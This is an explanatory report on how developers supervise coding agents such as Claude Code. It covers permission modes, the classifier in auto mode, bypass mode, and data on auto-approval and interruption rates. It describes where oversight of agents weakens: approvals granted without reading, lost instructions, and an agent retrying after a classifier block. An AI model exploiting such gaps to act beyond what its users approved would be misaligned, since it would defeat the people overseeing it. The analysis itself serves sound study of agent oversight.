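# How developers' delegation and interruption habits change with experience of coding agents

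## How does a developer supervise a coding agent?

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits code, runs commands and works through a programming task in several steps. Examples include Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI) and Cursor. Because an agent acts directly, often on the developer's own machine, its mistakes can do more damage than a bad suggestion from an assistant that only suggests the next line. The developer therefore has to decide how much the agent may do without asking, and when to step in.

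Developers seem to supervise coding agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of Claude Code usage records, found that people who had used the tool for more sessions let the agent act without approval more often and also interrupted it more often. These users may have learned when to trust the agent, or they may have grown tired of its approval requests. People who disliked the tool may also have stopped using it, or the models and settings may have changed during data collection. To judge between these explanations, one needs to know what developers do when using such a tool.

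### One task from start to finish

Suppose a developer opens Claude Code in a project folder and asks it to fix the failing tests. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent would probably run the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. A single action, such as editing a file or running a command, is a tool call.

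A turn is all the work from the developer's message until the agent stops, whether because it has finished, has a question, or was interrupted by the developer. A turn may contain one tool call or dozens. If the developer then replies that the login page no longer loads, a second turn begins. The whole conversation is a session. Anthropic's glossary describes a session as tied to a project folder. A developer can resume an old session later or start a new one at any time with a short command.

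Partway through the task, the agent may stop to ask for permission to run the tests or change a file. This request is called a permission prompt. The developer can approve the action, refuse it, or approve it and tell the agent not to ask again about that kind of command.

A developer interrupts an agent by stopping it while it is still working. In Claude Code, pressing Esc cancels the running tool call, and the agent waits for a new instruction. A developer can also type a correction without pressing Esc. The agent reads it once its current tool calls finish and continues within the same turn, so the correction steers the agent without interrupting it. Refusing a permission prompt is not an interruption either, because the agent has already paused to ask.

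A developer who approves every action can object at each prompt and seldom needs to press Esc to interrupt the agent. Without the prompts, the same developer has to raise the same objections unasked, often by stopping the agent. Turning off the prompts could therefore by itself cause some rise in interruptions, without any change in how closely developers watch the agent.

### The permission settings

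The permission mode determines how often the prompts appear. A developer can set it in advance or switch it mid-session by pressing Shift+Tab. Claude Code used to start in what Anthropic now calls Manual mode. In this mode, the agent may read files in the project folder and run read-only commands but must ask before most edits and other commands. If fixing the failing tests means changing one file, the developer sees three prompts, for the first test run, the edit and the second test run.

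Developers can reduce these prompts without leaving Manual mode by writing allow-rules, entries in a settings file that approve certain commands in advance. With a rule for the test command, only the prompt for the edit remains. Some rules are much broader. One that approves every Python command lets the agent do nearly anything, since Python can delete files or send data over the network. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands by hand as of June 2026. Developers can also write deny-rules, which block an action in every mode.

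The remaining settings change the baseline itself. The table applies each one to the failing tests.

| Setting | What the agent may do without asking | Permission prompts in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Read files, run read-only commands | Three: test run, edit, test run |
| Manual with an allow-rule for the tests | The same, plus the test command | One: the edit |
| Accept edits | The same as Manual, plus edits and simple file commands in the project folder | Two: both test runs |
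| Plan | Explore the project, but not edit it | The plan, then whatever the mode chosen for the work requires |
| Auto mode | Read and edit in the project folder; most other actions need a classifier's clearance | Normally none |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | None |

Auto-approve settings let the agent act without asking the user to approve each action. Accepting edits is a partial form of auto-approve. Bypass mode goes further and prompts the user only for a few actions, such as deleting the home directory. Anthropic recommends this mode only for isolated environments where the agent cannot damage the host machine. It reported that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

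Auto mode also spares the developer the prompts, but a second AI model, called a classifier, checks the agent's actions instead. It skips routine reads and edits in the project folder and actions already covered by a rule. By default, it lets the agent install the packages a project declares and push code to the project's own repository. It blocks production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage, commands that download code and immediately run it, and many other actions. When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent can try another approach. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

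Anthropic's study uses data from late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed, so auto-approval in that data means a developer had removed the check rather than handed it to a classifier. Auto mode has since become the default, so new users now start with about the same level of automatic approval that experienced users in 2025 had to opt into.

Other coding agents offer similar choices. Codex has a sandbox mode, which limits what commands can reach, and a separate approval policy, which determines when the agent must ask for approval (Flowhat, *Why Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code*, 2026). Codex's Auto-review and Full Access modes roughly correspond to Claude Code's auto mode and bypass. Cursor combines lists of approved commands, a sandbox, and a classifier also named Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's Auto-review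 is now the default for new users.

### Control before, during and after the work

Besides responding to permission prompts, a developer can control a coding agent before it acts, through the wording of the request and a file of standing instructions that the agent loads at the start of every session. In plan mode, the developer reads a proposal first, and can send it back with changes or approve it and choose a permission mode for the work that follows. In auto mode, the classifier treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block pushes. This protection can fail, because Claude Code summarises long conversations to save space and the summary may omit the instruction.

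While the agent works, the developer can answer permission prompts, queue corrections and interrupt it. The developer can also guide the agent by answering its questions, though in auto mode Claude Code encourages it to keep going without asking.

After the agent ends its turn, the developer reads the changes, tries out the program, and perhaps sends pushback, meaning a correction, rejection or failure report. Claude Code also saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the developer can return to an earlier state. Reviewing afterwards is therefore good enough for many edits. But the saved copies cover only files, so they can't restore a deleted database or unsend a message. The developer has to control such actions before they happen.

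How much a developer relies on each of these depends on the division of labour with the agent. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish five roles for the user, in order of rising autonomy for the agent:

- An operator plans and directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator shares planning and execution with the agent and can take over its part at any time.
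- A consultant leaves the planning and the work to the agent but gives feedback and direction, and can pause it.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or wants a consequential action signed off.
- An observer can read the agent's logs and switch it off, and has no other control.

As a developer's role moves from operator to approver to observer, their control shifts from during the work to before and after it. An operator makes decisions throughout, while an approver relies mostly on what was settled beforehand and on checking the result. An observer cannot correct the agent at all while it runs.

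A developer using Claude Code in Manual mode, who approves actions constantly but can also edit the files directly, is closer to a collaborator than an approver. Feng and colleagues class an agent that must consult its user before every action as having low autonomy, however capable it is. The developer's role is much nearer to that of an approver in Auto mode with a few rules that force a prompt for risky commands.

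Bypass mode is harder to classify. The absence of permission prompts makes the user an observer, but in an open terminal they can still press Esc or queue corrections, which are a consultant's means of control. Whether the developer is a consultant in practice depends on whether they are watching the screen. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision by the people who build the agent. In Claude Code, users make much of that decision themselves and can change it several times an hour.

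### Three things that "experience" can mean

The claim that experienced users supervise differently is ambiguous unless we say what they have experience of. Anthropic's study measures tenure, a user's experience with the tool, by the number of sessions so far rather than the time since sign-up. Anthropic published the tenure figures on 18 February 2026, and they cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, 152 days earlier. A user who had reached 750 sessions by then, the highest count the study quotes, must have averaged about five sessions a day. The high-tenure users in this data are therefore very heavy users, who may also differ from other users in ways besides experience, such as the kind of project they work on or how much they liked the tool from the start.

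The session count also depends on working habits. A developer who clears the conversation after each small task accumulates sessions faster than one who resumes the same conversation all week. Because sessions are counted per account, someone who has used Codex for a year is recorded as a beginner when they start using Claude Code.

Programming experience is separate from experience with coding agents. A developer who has programmed for twenty years may be using an agent for the first time, while a student may have run hundreds of sessions. Studies of the two kinds of experience are easy to conflate. Sarkar (2025), which Anthropic mentions as related work, found that experienced developers are more likely to accept code written by an agent, but "experienced" there refers to programming. The result doesn't show how the same person's behavior changes between their tenth session with an agent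 and their five-hundredth.

The effects of experience are also hard to separate from those of product changes, because a new model or default reaches everyone at about the same time. Users who gained sessions between October and January were also using a newer product in January.

### What usage records contain

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from logs that the tools produce. Claude Code can export its logs to a company's own monitoring system. According to Anthropic's documentation, it logs the start of each session, groups tool calls under the user message that triggered them, and can record the time spent waiting for a permission decision separately from the time the action took. It leaves out message text and tool call details unless somebody switches them on. In Cowork, a sister product, Anthropic also logs the source of each decision, with separate labels for an approval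 built into the settings, a lasting approval by the user, a temporary one, a rejection and an abort. Codex logs the approval policy and sandbox mode at the start of a session and a separate event for each tool decision, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026).

Records like these are good evidence of which mode a session ran in, how many actions a user refused, and in what share of turns somebody interrupted the agent. They don't show whether the user was paying attention. A vendor that Anthropic hired for an experiment gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. A usage log would record the other 910 as approvals, indistinguishable from those of people who had read the command and found it harmless. The testers were not working on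 their own projects and so had less to lose, and Anthropic published the result while arguing for auto mode, so working developers may well approve such commands less often. Even a much lower rate would make approval clicks a poor measure of whether anyone had read the request.

The time a permission prompt stays open doesn't show how carefully the developer reviewed the request. If a prompt was open for forty seconds, the developer may have been reading it closely or may have been away from the keyboard. A session that bypasses permission prompts and has no interruptions is even harder to interpret, because the developer may have followed every line and found nothing to object to, or may not have been watching. Interruptions are more informative, since someone has to be at the keyboard to make them, but developers interrupt for different reasons. Those Anthropic identified include supplying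 missing technical context and giving up on an agent that was slow or hanging. Privacy constraints prevented the researchers from reading the conversations, so they had Claude sort the reasons into groups.

Much of the review that follows a turn happens outside the tool and isn't logged. A developer may read the changes in a separate editor, or a colleague may check them before they go into the shared code. The logs also don't show whether a developer who read a command or change understood it. For example, a developer can study a command for a minute, misjudge what it will delete, and approve it.

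## What did the Claude Code usage data show?

Anthropic's February 2026 study, by Miles McCain and nineteen colleagues, charts how often Claude Code users ran the agent on full auto-approve and how often they interrupted it. Both rates rose as users accumulated sessions. The study also covers how long the agent works unaided, which industries use agents and how risky the agents' actions are.

### How Anthropic built the two curves

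Anthropic had usage data from its public API and from Claude Code, but only the Claude Code data was useful for studying experience. Other companies connect their own software to Claude through the API, where the researchers see individual requests and cannot reliably join them into sessions. Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so the researchers could link a user's requests across sessions and count how many sessions that user had run.

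The curves cover only interactive use. Anthropic doesn't explain why it left out accounts opened before the September 2025 cut-off, but doing so keeps people who had used the tool since the spring from being counted as beginners.

The horizontal axis counts sessions on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same width. A steady climb on this chart would therefore mean fast change early on and slow change later, which matters for interpreting Anthropic's description of the rise in auto-approval as "gradual". Going from 50 to 750 sessions takes just under four doublings. If a rise of 20 percentage points were spread evenly along the axis, users would gain about five points between sessions 50 and 100, and another five between sessions 375 and 750.

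Anthropic also smoothed the lines with LOWESS, which fits a short trend to the nearby data at each position on the axis and gives the nearest points the most weight. The bandwidth was 0.15, which normally means that each fit uses the closest 15% of the points. Smoothing removes jitter but also rounds off sudden jumps, so if many users had changed their settings at about the same session count, the chart would show a slope instead of a step.

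Around each line is a confidence band, a range that expresses the uncertainty from having a limited number of observations. For interruptions, Anthropic used a 95% Wilson score interval. When users interrupt a share p of n turns, the interval runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The width of a confidence interval depends mostly on the sample size. If users interrupted 9% of 10,000 turns, the 95% interval would run from about 8.5% to 9.6%; with 400 turns, it would run from about 6.6% to 12.2%. Few accounts had reached very high session counts by February, and the bands widen at that end of the chart. The captions of these two charts don't give sample sizes, though others in the study do, so the number of users or turns behind each point is unknown.

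The uncertainty is probably larger than the band shows. The Wilson formula treats turns as independent, but they aren't, since one impatient person may account for dozens of interruptions. The problem is worst at high session counts, where fewer people supply the data.

### Two rates with different units

| | Full auto-approve | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| What the rate counts | Share of sessions | Share of turns |
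| New users | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | 5% (around 10 sessions) |
| Experienced users | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) | Around 9% (no session count given) |

The caption to the first chart describes auto-approval as letting Claude run without any manual approval. A session in bypass mode clearly fits. The main text doesn't list the settings that qualify, so it is less clear whether Anthropic also counted sessions in Manual mode where the user's allow-rules covered every command, or sessions where the agent only read files and so needed no approval. If it did, part of the rise could come from users adding allow-rules over time, which means trusting more individual commands rather than trusting the agent with everything.

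The rate is also an average over many people. A figure of 20% could mean that every newcomer uses full auto-approve in one session out of five, or that one newcomer in five always uses it and the rest never do. Anthropic takes the gradual rise as a sign that trust accumulates steadily, but the group's curve would also rise gradually if each person switched once and for good, some at session 30 and others at session 300. Such a switch is possible because a developer can set the permission mode in advance for all later sessions. Finding out whether trust builds gradually in an individual would require tracking individual accounts, and the published curve shows only the group average.

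The interruption rate is a share of turns, while the auto-approval rate is a share of sessions. A session usually contains several turns, so interruptions in 9% of turns affect well over 9% of sessions. For example, if every session had ten turns and each turn had the same chance of being interrupted, about 40% of sessions would include at least one interruption at the newcomers' rate of 5%, and about 61% would at 9%. The two percentages therefore don't show that users auto-approve four times as often as they interrupt.

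The points of comparison differ too. "New" means fewer than 50 sessions in one case and around 10 in the other, and Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions the 9% refers to beyond calling those users more experienced. It also doesn't report the two rates for the same sessions. The charts therefore show that both habits become more common with experience, but not that the people who stopped approving are the people who interrupt more.

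### A small rise or a large one?

Two articles describe the increase in interruptions differently. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says the rate "ticks up slightly" and that experienced users leave the agent alone in more than 90% of its work steps. *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study*, from the AI engineering newsletter Latent Space, says experienced users interrupt "almost twice as often".

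Newcomers interrupt about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. Both descriptions of that rise are correct, since it is four percentage points and also an increase of 80%. The 80% figure is the better guide to whether habits change with experience, because a change of that size in a common behaviour is unlikely to be noise. The Decoder's description is more useful for judging how much correction a working agent gets through interruptions, since even experienced users let 91% of turns run to their end.

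The Decoder, however, goes a little too far in treating the 91% of turns that users didn't interrupt as turns in which nobody intervened. In those turns, a user may still have refused a permission prompt, queued a correction, or answered a question from the agent. Many turns also finish before anyone would think of stopping them, since the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 91% therefore doesn't measure how much work goes unsupervised.

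Neither reading settles whether the extra interruptions make up for the lost approvals, which is the issue that matters most for Anthropic's interpretation. In the earlier example of the failing tests, a developer in Manual mode had three chances to object within a single turn, and someone who turns off the prompts gives up all three. Whether four more interruptions per hundred turns make up for that depends on how often people used to refuse those prompts, and the study doesn't report a refusal rate. The extra interruptions may more than make up for the lost prompts if newcomers refuse almost none of them, but they replace only a fraction of the objections if newcomers refuse one in ten.

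Latent Space also gives a higher figure for auto-approval, a rise to more than 50%, whereas Anthropic's text gives "over 40%" by 750 sessions. The newsletter may have taken its number from the far end of the chart, where the data come from the fewest users, so the figure in the text is safer to use.

Anthropic found more interruptions on complex tasks across users in general. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupt more often during complex tasks, but Anthropic's charts don't support this because they break down interruptions by tenure and by complexity separately.

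### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic attributes the rises in both auto-approval and interruptions, which may seem contradictory, to a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action before the agent takes it, so they rarely have a reason to stop it mid-task. Experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong or needs redirecting. Anthropic suggests more tentatively that they may also have developed better instincts for when to intervene. It concludes that people who approve less "aren't necessarily abnegating oversight", and that the rise in interruptions indicates some form of active monitoring.

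This explanation combines two claims that need separating. One, as already noted, is that turning off the prompts turns objections into interruptions, however closely the user is watching. The other is that experienced users watch the agent and know when to act.

Some simple arithmetic indicates how much the mechanical claim would have to explain on its own. Suppose that experience changes only how many sessions run on full auto-approve, and that the interruption rate within each kind of session stays the same for everyone. Call the rate m in sessions that still have prompts and a in fully auto-approved ones. If shares of sessions are roughly shares of turns, Anthropic's figures give

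0.8m + 0.2a = 5%, for new users, and
0.6m + 0.4a = 9%, for experienced users.

By this calculation, users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns when the agent never asks for approval and about 1% when it does. The estimate is rough because auto-approved sessions may contain more or fewer turns than others. If half of the experienced users' turns ran on full auto-approve, the rates would be about 16% and 2%.

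Either way, the gap is wide but possible. If the true gap is much narrower, turning off the prompts cannot explain the whole rise, and experienced users must also interrupt more within the same kind of session. They might be watching more closely, attempting harder work or losing patience sooner. Anthropic could narrow this down by publishing separate interruption rates for auto-approved and other sessions among users with the same tenure.

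The researchers find support for their account in data from the public API. They had Claude judge whether a human was involved in each tool call. Claude found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on the most complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The researchers suggest that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who grant more independence.

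That second reason uses the Claude Code finding to explain the API figures, so the API figures can't count as independent evidence for that finding. Anthropic says it cannot measure tenure on the API. The percentages are upper bounds, because when the researchers checked Claude's judgments by hand, they found that Claude sometimes reported a human where there was none. The API result is compatible with the account of experienced users, but it would look much the same if experience made no difference.

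### The authors' caveats

Anthropic's most important caveat is that part of the shift may reflect users adjusting the product to suit preferences they already had. New accounts started in Manual mode, so almost any change a user made to get fewer prompts would raise the auto-approve rate. Some users may have wanted a freer agent from the first day but taken twenty sessions to find the setting, and on the chart they look the same as users whose trust had grown. Anthropic repeats in a footnote that some of the pattern may come from the product's design. Auto mode is now the default, so a repeat of the study with new accounts would start from a different baseline.

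Anthropic expects the interruption rate to level off as users settle into a stable way of supervising. It thinks this may already be happening among the most experienced users, but the confidence bands there are too wide to tell. Readers therefore can't extend the curve to predict the rate after 1,500 sessions, or assume that 9% is a ceiling.

According to the same footnote, experienced users may interrupt more because they take on more demanding tasks, which need more human input. Anthropic did not adjust the tenure curves for task difficulty. Task difficulty is a serious alternative to the explanation that users develop better instincts, because harder tasks would make the curve rise even if nobody's judgment improved.

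It is unclear how far the finding generalizes, because all the data come from one company's product over a few months in late 2025 and early 2026. The sessions are overwhelmingly software work, which the researchers note suits this style of supervision unusually well, since a developer can run the code, compare it with the previous version and review it before release. They expect the shift to be slower or take a different form in fields where checking the agent's work takes the same expertise as doing it. For example, a lawyer can't run a test suite on a contract that an agent has drafted.

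The pattern differed even within Anthropic, where staff intervened less often per session over the autumn, although this compares months rather than levels of experience.

Some of the study's other limitations matter less for these two charts. For instance, the study relies on Claude to classify conversations, but stopping the agent and changing a permission setting are things the user does in the product, so Anthropic can count them without a model's interpretation. Anthropic doesn't discuss whether its heaviest users already differed from the others at the start, and this omission matters more than any of the limitations it lists.

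Anthropic said it planned to extend the analysis as agents change. A later Anthropic report builds on this work, using about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It examines whether people without coding experience can direct an agent through technical tasks, so it is about programming skill rather than how long people have used the agent.

### From usage data to policy

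Anthropic bases a recommendation to governments on the tenure curves. It thinks it is too early to require particular ways of supervising agents, but it is confident that regulators should not make humans approve every action, because such rules will create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". It says regulators should instead ask whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene effectively. It advises companies that build agents to give users a trustworthy view of what the agent is doing and simple ways to redirect it. Anthropic held this view before the study and says the findings reinforce it.

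The claim about friction has reasonable support. If experienced users turn off approvals in over 40% of their sessions, a law requiring approvals would impose something that many of them have chosen to avoid. But unless the share is well above 40%, more than half of the sessions run by these users still have at least some approval in place. Anthropic's phrase that users "tend to shift" from approval to monitoring therefore describes a sizeable minority of sessions, and the curve alone doesn't show that step-by-step approval is a beginner's habit that people outgrow.

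The safety claim has much less evidence behind it. Testing it would require comparing how many harmful actions users catch when they approve each step with how many they catch when they watch and interrupt. Neither chart measures harm, mistakes or the quality of the finished work, and experienced users' preference for a way of supervising doesn't show that it is safe. Anthropic's later experiment, in which most paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command, is more relevant, but it shows that approval is weak without showing that monitoring works well. Anthropic also sells the agent that rules requiring approval would slow down, which is a reason to want the comparison before accepting the conclusion.

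TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls are to do with* repeats the advice against mandatory approval but omits the tenure findings, and it twice misattributes the work to OpenAI. The Decoder reports both the curves and the advice.

Anthropic's argument is also against the strictest possible rule, which would require approval of every action. A regulator could instead require approval only for actions that cannot be undone, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the tool calls on its public API appear to be irreversible, so this narrower rule would interrupt very little work and largely avoid the objection about friction.

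## Do other data on coding agents show the same pattern?

The two curves come from Anthropic's own records of its product, so the natural way to check them is against data from other sources. Repeating the study in full would require three facts about the same users: how many sessions they had run, how often they let the agent act without approval, and how often they interrupted it. The closest studies supply one or two of these, and most measure a different kind of experience, such as years of programming, or don't measure experience at all.

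### Interruptions in public session logs

The best record of interruptions from outside Anthropic is SWE-chat, a dataset that Stanford University researchers collected from public code repositories. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users and more than 700 repositories, with over 229,000 user prompts and about 2 million tool calls. The logs run from January to September 2026 and come from developers who had installed Entire, an open-source program that logs coding-agent sessions and links each log to the resulting commit (a set of changes saved to the project's history). About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, and the researchers counted interruptions only in these so that they could compare the result with Anthropic's.

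Users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after 45.7%, so they objected to about half of what the agent did. The pushback figure is rougher because the researchers used a small language model to recognise pushback, and it matched human judgment on only 79 of 100 test prompts. Interruptions are marked in the log.

The 4.5% rate is close to the 5% Anthropic found among newcomers and half the 9% it found among experienced users. This is a little surprising, since people who install a new logging tool for coding agents are unlikely to be beginners. The difference may come from how the two groups collected their data. Entire's log reaches the public repository only if the developer commits some work, so SWE-chat misses sessions the user abandoned, and some of those probably ended in an interruption. The median turn in SWE-chat also lasted about 20 seconds, against 45 in Anthropic's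 study, which gave users less time to interrupt.

However, in 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to hand over a finished plan, at which point Claude Code waits for the user's decision anyway. Stopping the agent there is more like refusing a permission prompt than halting work in progress. Without those cases, the interruption rate would be nearer 4%.

Baumann and colleagues do not break down any result by the user's experience. They do sort sessions by the user's behaviour, and the most common type is the "expert nitpicker", who keeps to one goal and makes precise technical corrections. But a language model assigned this label from the transcript of a single session, and a skilled programmer could receive it on their first day with an agent. The labels are also not very stable across a user's sessions. When the researchers gave each user the label that most of their sessions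 had, it matched about three-quarters of the individual sessions.

The 4.5% interruption rate is an average over all users, so it can't show whether interruptions rise with tenure. It could be 4.5% even if users interrupted 3% of turns when they were new and 6% later. The rate also stayed roughly level from January to September, although people who joined in February had many more sessions behind them by the autumn. That doesn't rule out Anthropic's curve, because the dataset grew from 205 repositories in the April release to 707 in September, and new users may have kept the average down while earlier users interrupted more.

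SWE-chat also measures delegation, but differently from Anthropic. It counts a session as "vibe coding" if the agent wrote more than 99% of the lines the developer committed. The share of such sessions rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months, but the interruption rate did not rise with it. Across coding modes, the interruption rate ranged from 3.5% to 5.2%. The highest rate is about 50% above the lowest, which is not small compared with the 80% rise in Anthropic's data, though Baumann and colleagues call the rate stable.

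Coding mode records who wrote the code but not what the agent could do without asking, so it can't show that delegation leaves interruptions unchanged. A developer who approved every edit by hand and one who bypassed all prompts both count as vibe coders if they committed what the agent wrote.

SWE-chat could support a better test, since its data are public and 78% of its users contributed more than one session. Comparing each person's early sessions with their later ones would avoid comparing different people. However, the count would start when the developer installed Entire, not when they first used an agent. Users average about 30 sessions each, so the data would provide little evidence about habits at session 750. Entire's own repository also supplies about 16% of the sessions, so one software team's habits would weigh heavily in the results.

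Jellyfish, a company that sells analytics on software teams, has a second set of Claude Code records. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* defines supervision as the share of a turn's time in which the human was active, and counts anything up to 30% as low. Supervision was low in 9% of ordinary turns and 83% of the longest 0.1%. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because one minute of attention is half of a two-minute turn and about 1% of a ninety-minute one. The analysts acknowledge that they cannot distinguish an interruption from a message that gives the agent more context. They also don't compare new users with old ones, so their figures are relevant to long tasks but don't show whether habits change with experience.

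### What developers with more AI experience will accept

The outside evidence on delegation is better. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed professional developers at Microsoft about which parts of their work they wanted AI to take on and which they did not. They ran the survey in July 2025, according to their paper *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), which uses the same responses. They invited 8,000 developers and received 1,193 replies. They kept 448 after discarding careless or incomplete replies, people with no AI experience and 412 respondents who had written too little to classify.

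Developers answered in their own words, and the researchers placed each answer on a five-level scale according to the most autonomy the person would tolerate for that task. Three language models from different companies sorted the answers under fixed rules, and the majority determined the level. Two researchers re-coded a random sample by hand and agreed closely with the models. The table's comparison with Claude Code is approximate because the survey asked about AI tools in general.

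| Level | What the developer keeps | What the AI does | Nearest equivalent in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything | Nothing | Not using it |
| 2 | Deciding and acting | Makes suggestions | Asking it questions without letting it edit |
| 3 | Sign-off before the work takes effect | Produces the work | Manual mode |
| 4 | An optional veto | Decides and acts | Auto-approve, with the user ready to step in |
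| 5 | Almost nothing | Decides and acts | Bypass mode, with nobody watching |

About 74% of the answers fell at level 3 or below, 10% at level 4 and 16% at level 5. The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most here because the developer's approval is no longer compulsory at level 4. Developers who reported more experience with AI tools were more willing to accept level 4 or 5, with an odds ratio of 1.29 for each standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of experience. For a developer who would otherwise have a 26% chance of accepting these levels, one standard deviation more experience goes with a chance of about 31%.

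This effect is modest and uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.01 to 1.65, so the true ratio could be close to 1, the value that means no effect. The evidence for an association was stronger when Choudhuri and colleagues modelled all five levels together (p = 0.007). Years of software engineering experience did not predict how much autonomy a developer would accept. If experience matters to delegation, the relevant kind seems to be experience with AI.

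This test is stricter than Anthropic's in one respect because, unlike Anthropic's tenure curves, the model controlled for each person's tolerance for risk and enthusiasm for new technology. The association with AI experience is therefore not simply due to bolder people using AI more.

In other respects the test is much weaker. Developers rated their own experience, and those who like AI may overstate how much they have used it. The rating covered any AI tool, including assistants that only suggest code, so it doesn't measure how long someone has used a coding agent. The survey asked what people wanted from AI over the next one to three years, and a developer who wants an agent to run without sign-off may still approve every command at work. The results also don't cover interruption.

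Everything the researchers measured, including the type of task, accounted for about 7% of the variation in accepted autonomy. When the model also included each person's general leaning towards more or less autonomy, it accounted for 49%. Developers evidently differ a great deal in ways that neither their AI experience nor their tasks capture.

### How much autonomy developers report granting

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread among people who already use coding agents. In August and September 2026, they asked about current practice instead of wishes. They recruited through social media, referrals and Prolific, a platform that pays research participants. They kept 203 of 583 submissions, and most of those they rejected had been completed implausibly fast. The respondents had used coding agents for a median of 12 months, and 79%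 of them used Claude Code.

Each respondent rated how independently the agent worked on 11 activities, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variance in these ratings, and differences between activities explained 2.1%. The other 70.3% includes measurement error and differences in how individual developers adjust autonomy to the activity.

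The time someone has spent with agents is a characteristic of the developer, not the activity, so if it raises autonomy across the board, its effect must fall within that 27.6%. That share also includes any effects of temperament, an employer's rules and the kind of project, and the analysis does not separate them. The result is therefore consistent with an effect of time spent with agents but does not show that there is one.

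Wu and colleagues asked how long people had used agents, so their data could probably show whether developers with two years of use grant more autonomy than those with two months. The published results don't include that comparison. They used the answers only as a control in one regression, which tested whether developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions more carefully. Those developers approved actions without close review more often, with an odds ratio of 2.76 after the controls.

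The survey does show that developers who delegate more in one way tend to delegate more in another. The researchers asked how often people approved each of seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading sensitive files, without looking closely, and compared the answers with the autonomy ratings for the 11 activities. In 48 of the 77 pairs, developers who granted more autonomy also approved more often without close review, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.43. They did not appear to compensate with other safeguards, such as restricting the agent's access, since none of the 110 pairs that matched autonomy with a safeguard showed a significant link.

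Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving its actions either. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. These approvals would count as manual in usage records, so the share of sessions on auto-approve probably understates how much developers have delegated.

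Wu and colleagues provide less evidence on interruptions. They report that 57% of respondents watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), while 34% cited risky or destructive commands. But the survey didn't count interruptions, and the paper doesn't compare how often people intervene at different levels of autonomy or lengths of use. Wu and colleagues mention Anthropic's finding as one possible explanation for the light review of actions, but leave this as a hypothesis for later studies. Their paper therefore shouldn't count as a second source for the rise in interruptions.

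### Heavy users, experts and senior programmers

In *The asymmetry of token consumption*, published by Cursor, Hollick ranked users by how many tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) they had consumed over four weeks. The top 10% consumed nearly two-thirds of the total. In the most engaged group, 86.6% had started a new agent chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the 50th and 90th percentiles, a ratio of about 3.4. The gap was wider for chats started while at least two other agents were running, at 40.4% and 3.1%, a ratio of about 13.

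Cursor also reports that 81% of its power users used subagents on 29 June 2026, compared with 15% of users in the middle of the range. A subagent is a helper that the main agent launches to do part of a task.

Heavy users of Cursor clearly hand over more work at once, but token use doesn't measure how long someone has used the product. Someone who signed up last week and runs five agents all day ranks above someone who has used it lightly for two years. The comparison is also partly circular, because each additional agent uses tokens. Neither page covers approvals or interruptions.

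Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the later report, uses the largest dataset on user expertise, about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's command of the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce rates as an expert on that task, while a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language rates as a beginner.

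More expert users got more work out of each instruction. A novice's prompt typically set off about five actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's about twelve actions and 3,200 words. Much of that gap comes from other differences between the sessions. When the researchers compared sessions with the same kind of work, task value, month, occupation and model family, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 1.4 times as many actions, compared with 2.4 times in the raw figures.

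This is a form of delegation, but it differs from auto-approval, because in Manual mode an expert's prompt could set off twelve actions and the expert could still approve many of them one by one. The rating is also separate from tenure, since someone with a thousand sessions can still be a novice at a given task.

The rating also couldn't easily show whether experts correct the agent more, because Claude based it partly on whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. A finding that expert sessions contain more corrections would partly repeat the definition. The report's main findings concern output and success, not interruptions, and since the data are Anthropic's, they could not independently confirm the tenure curves.

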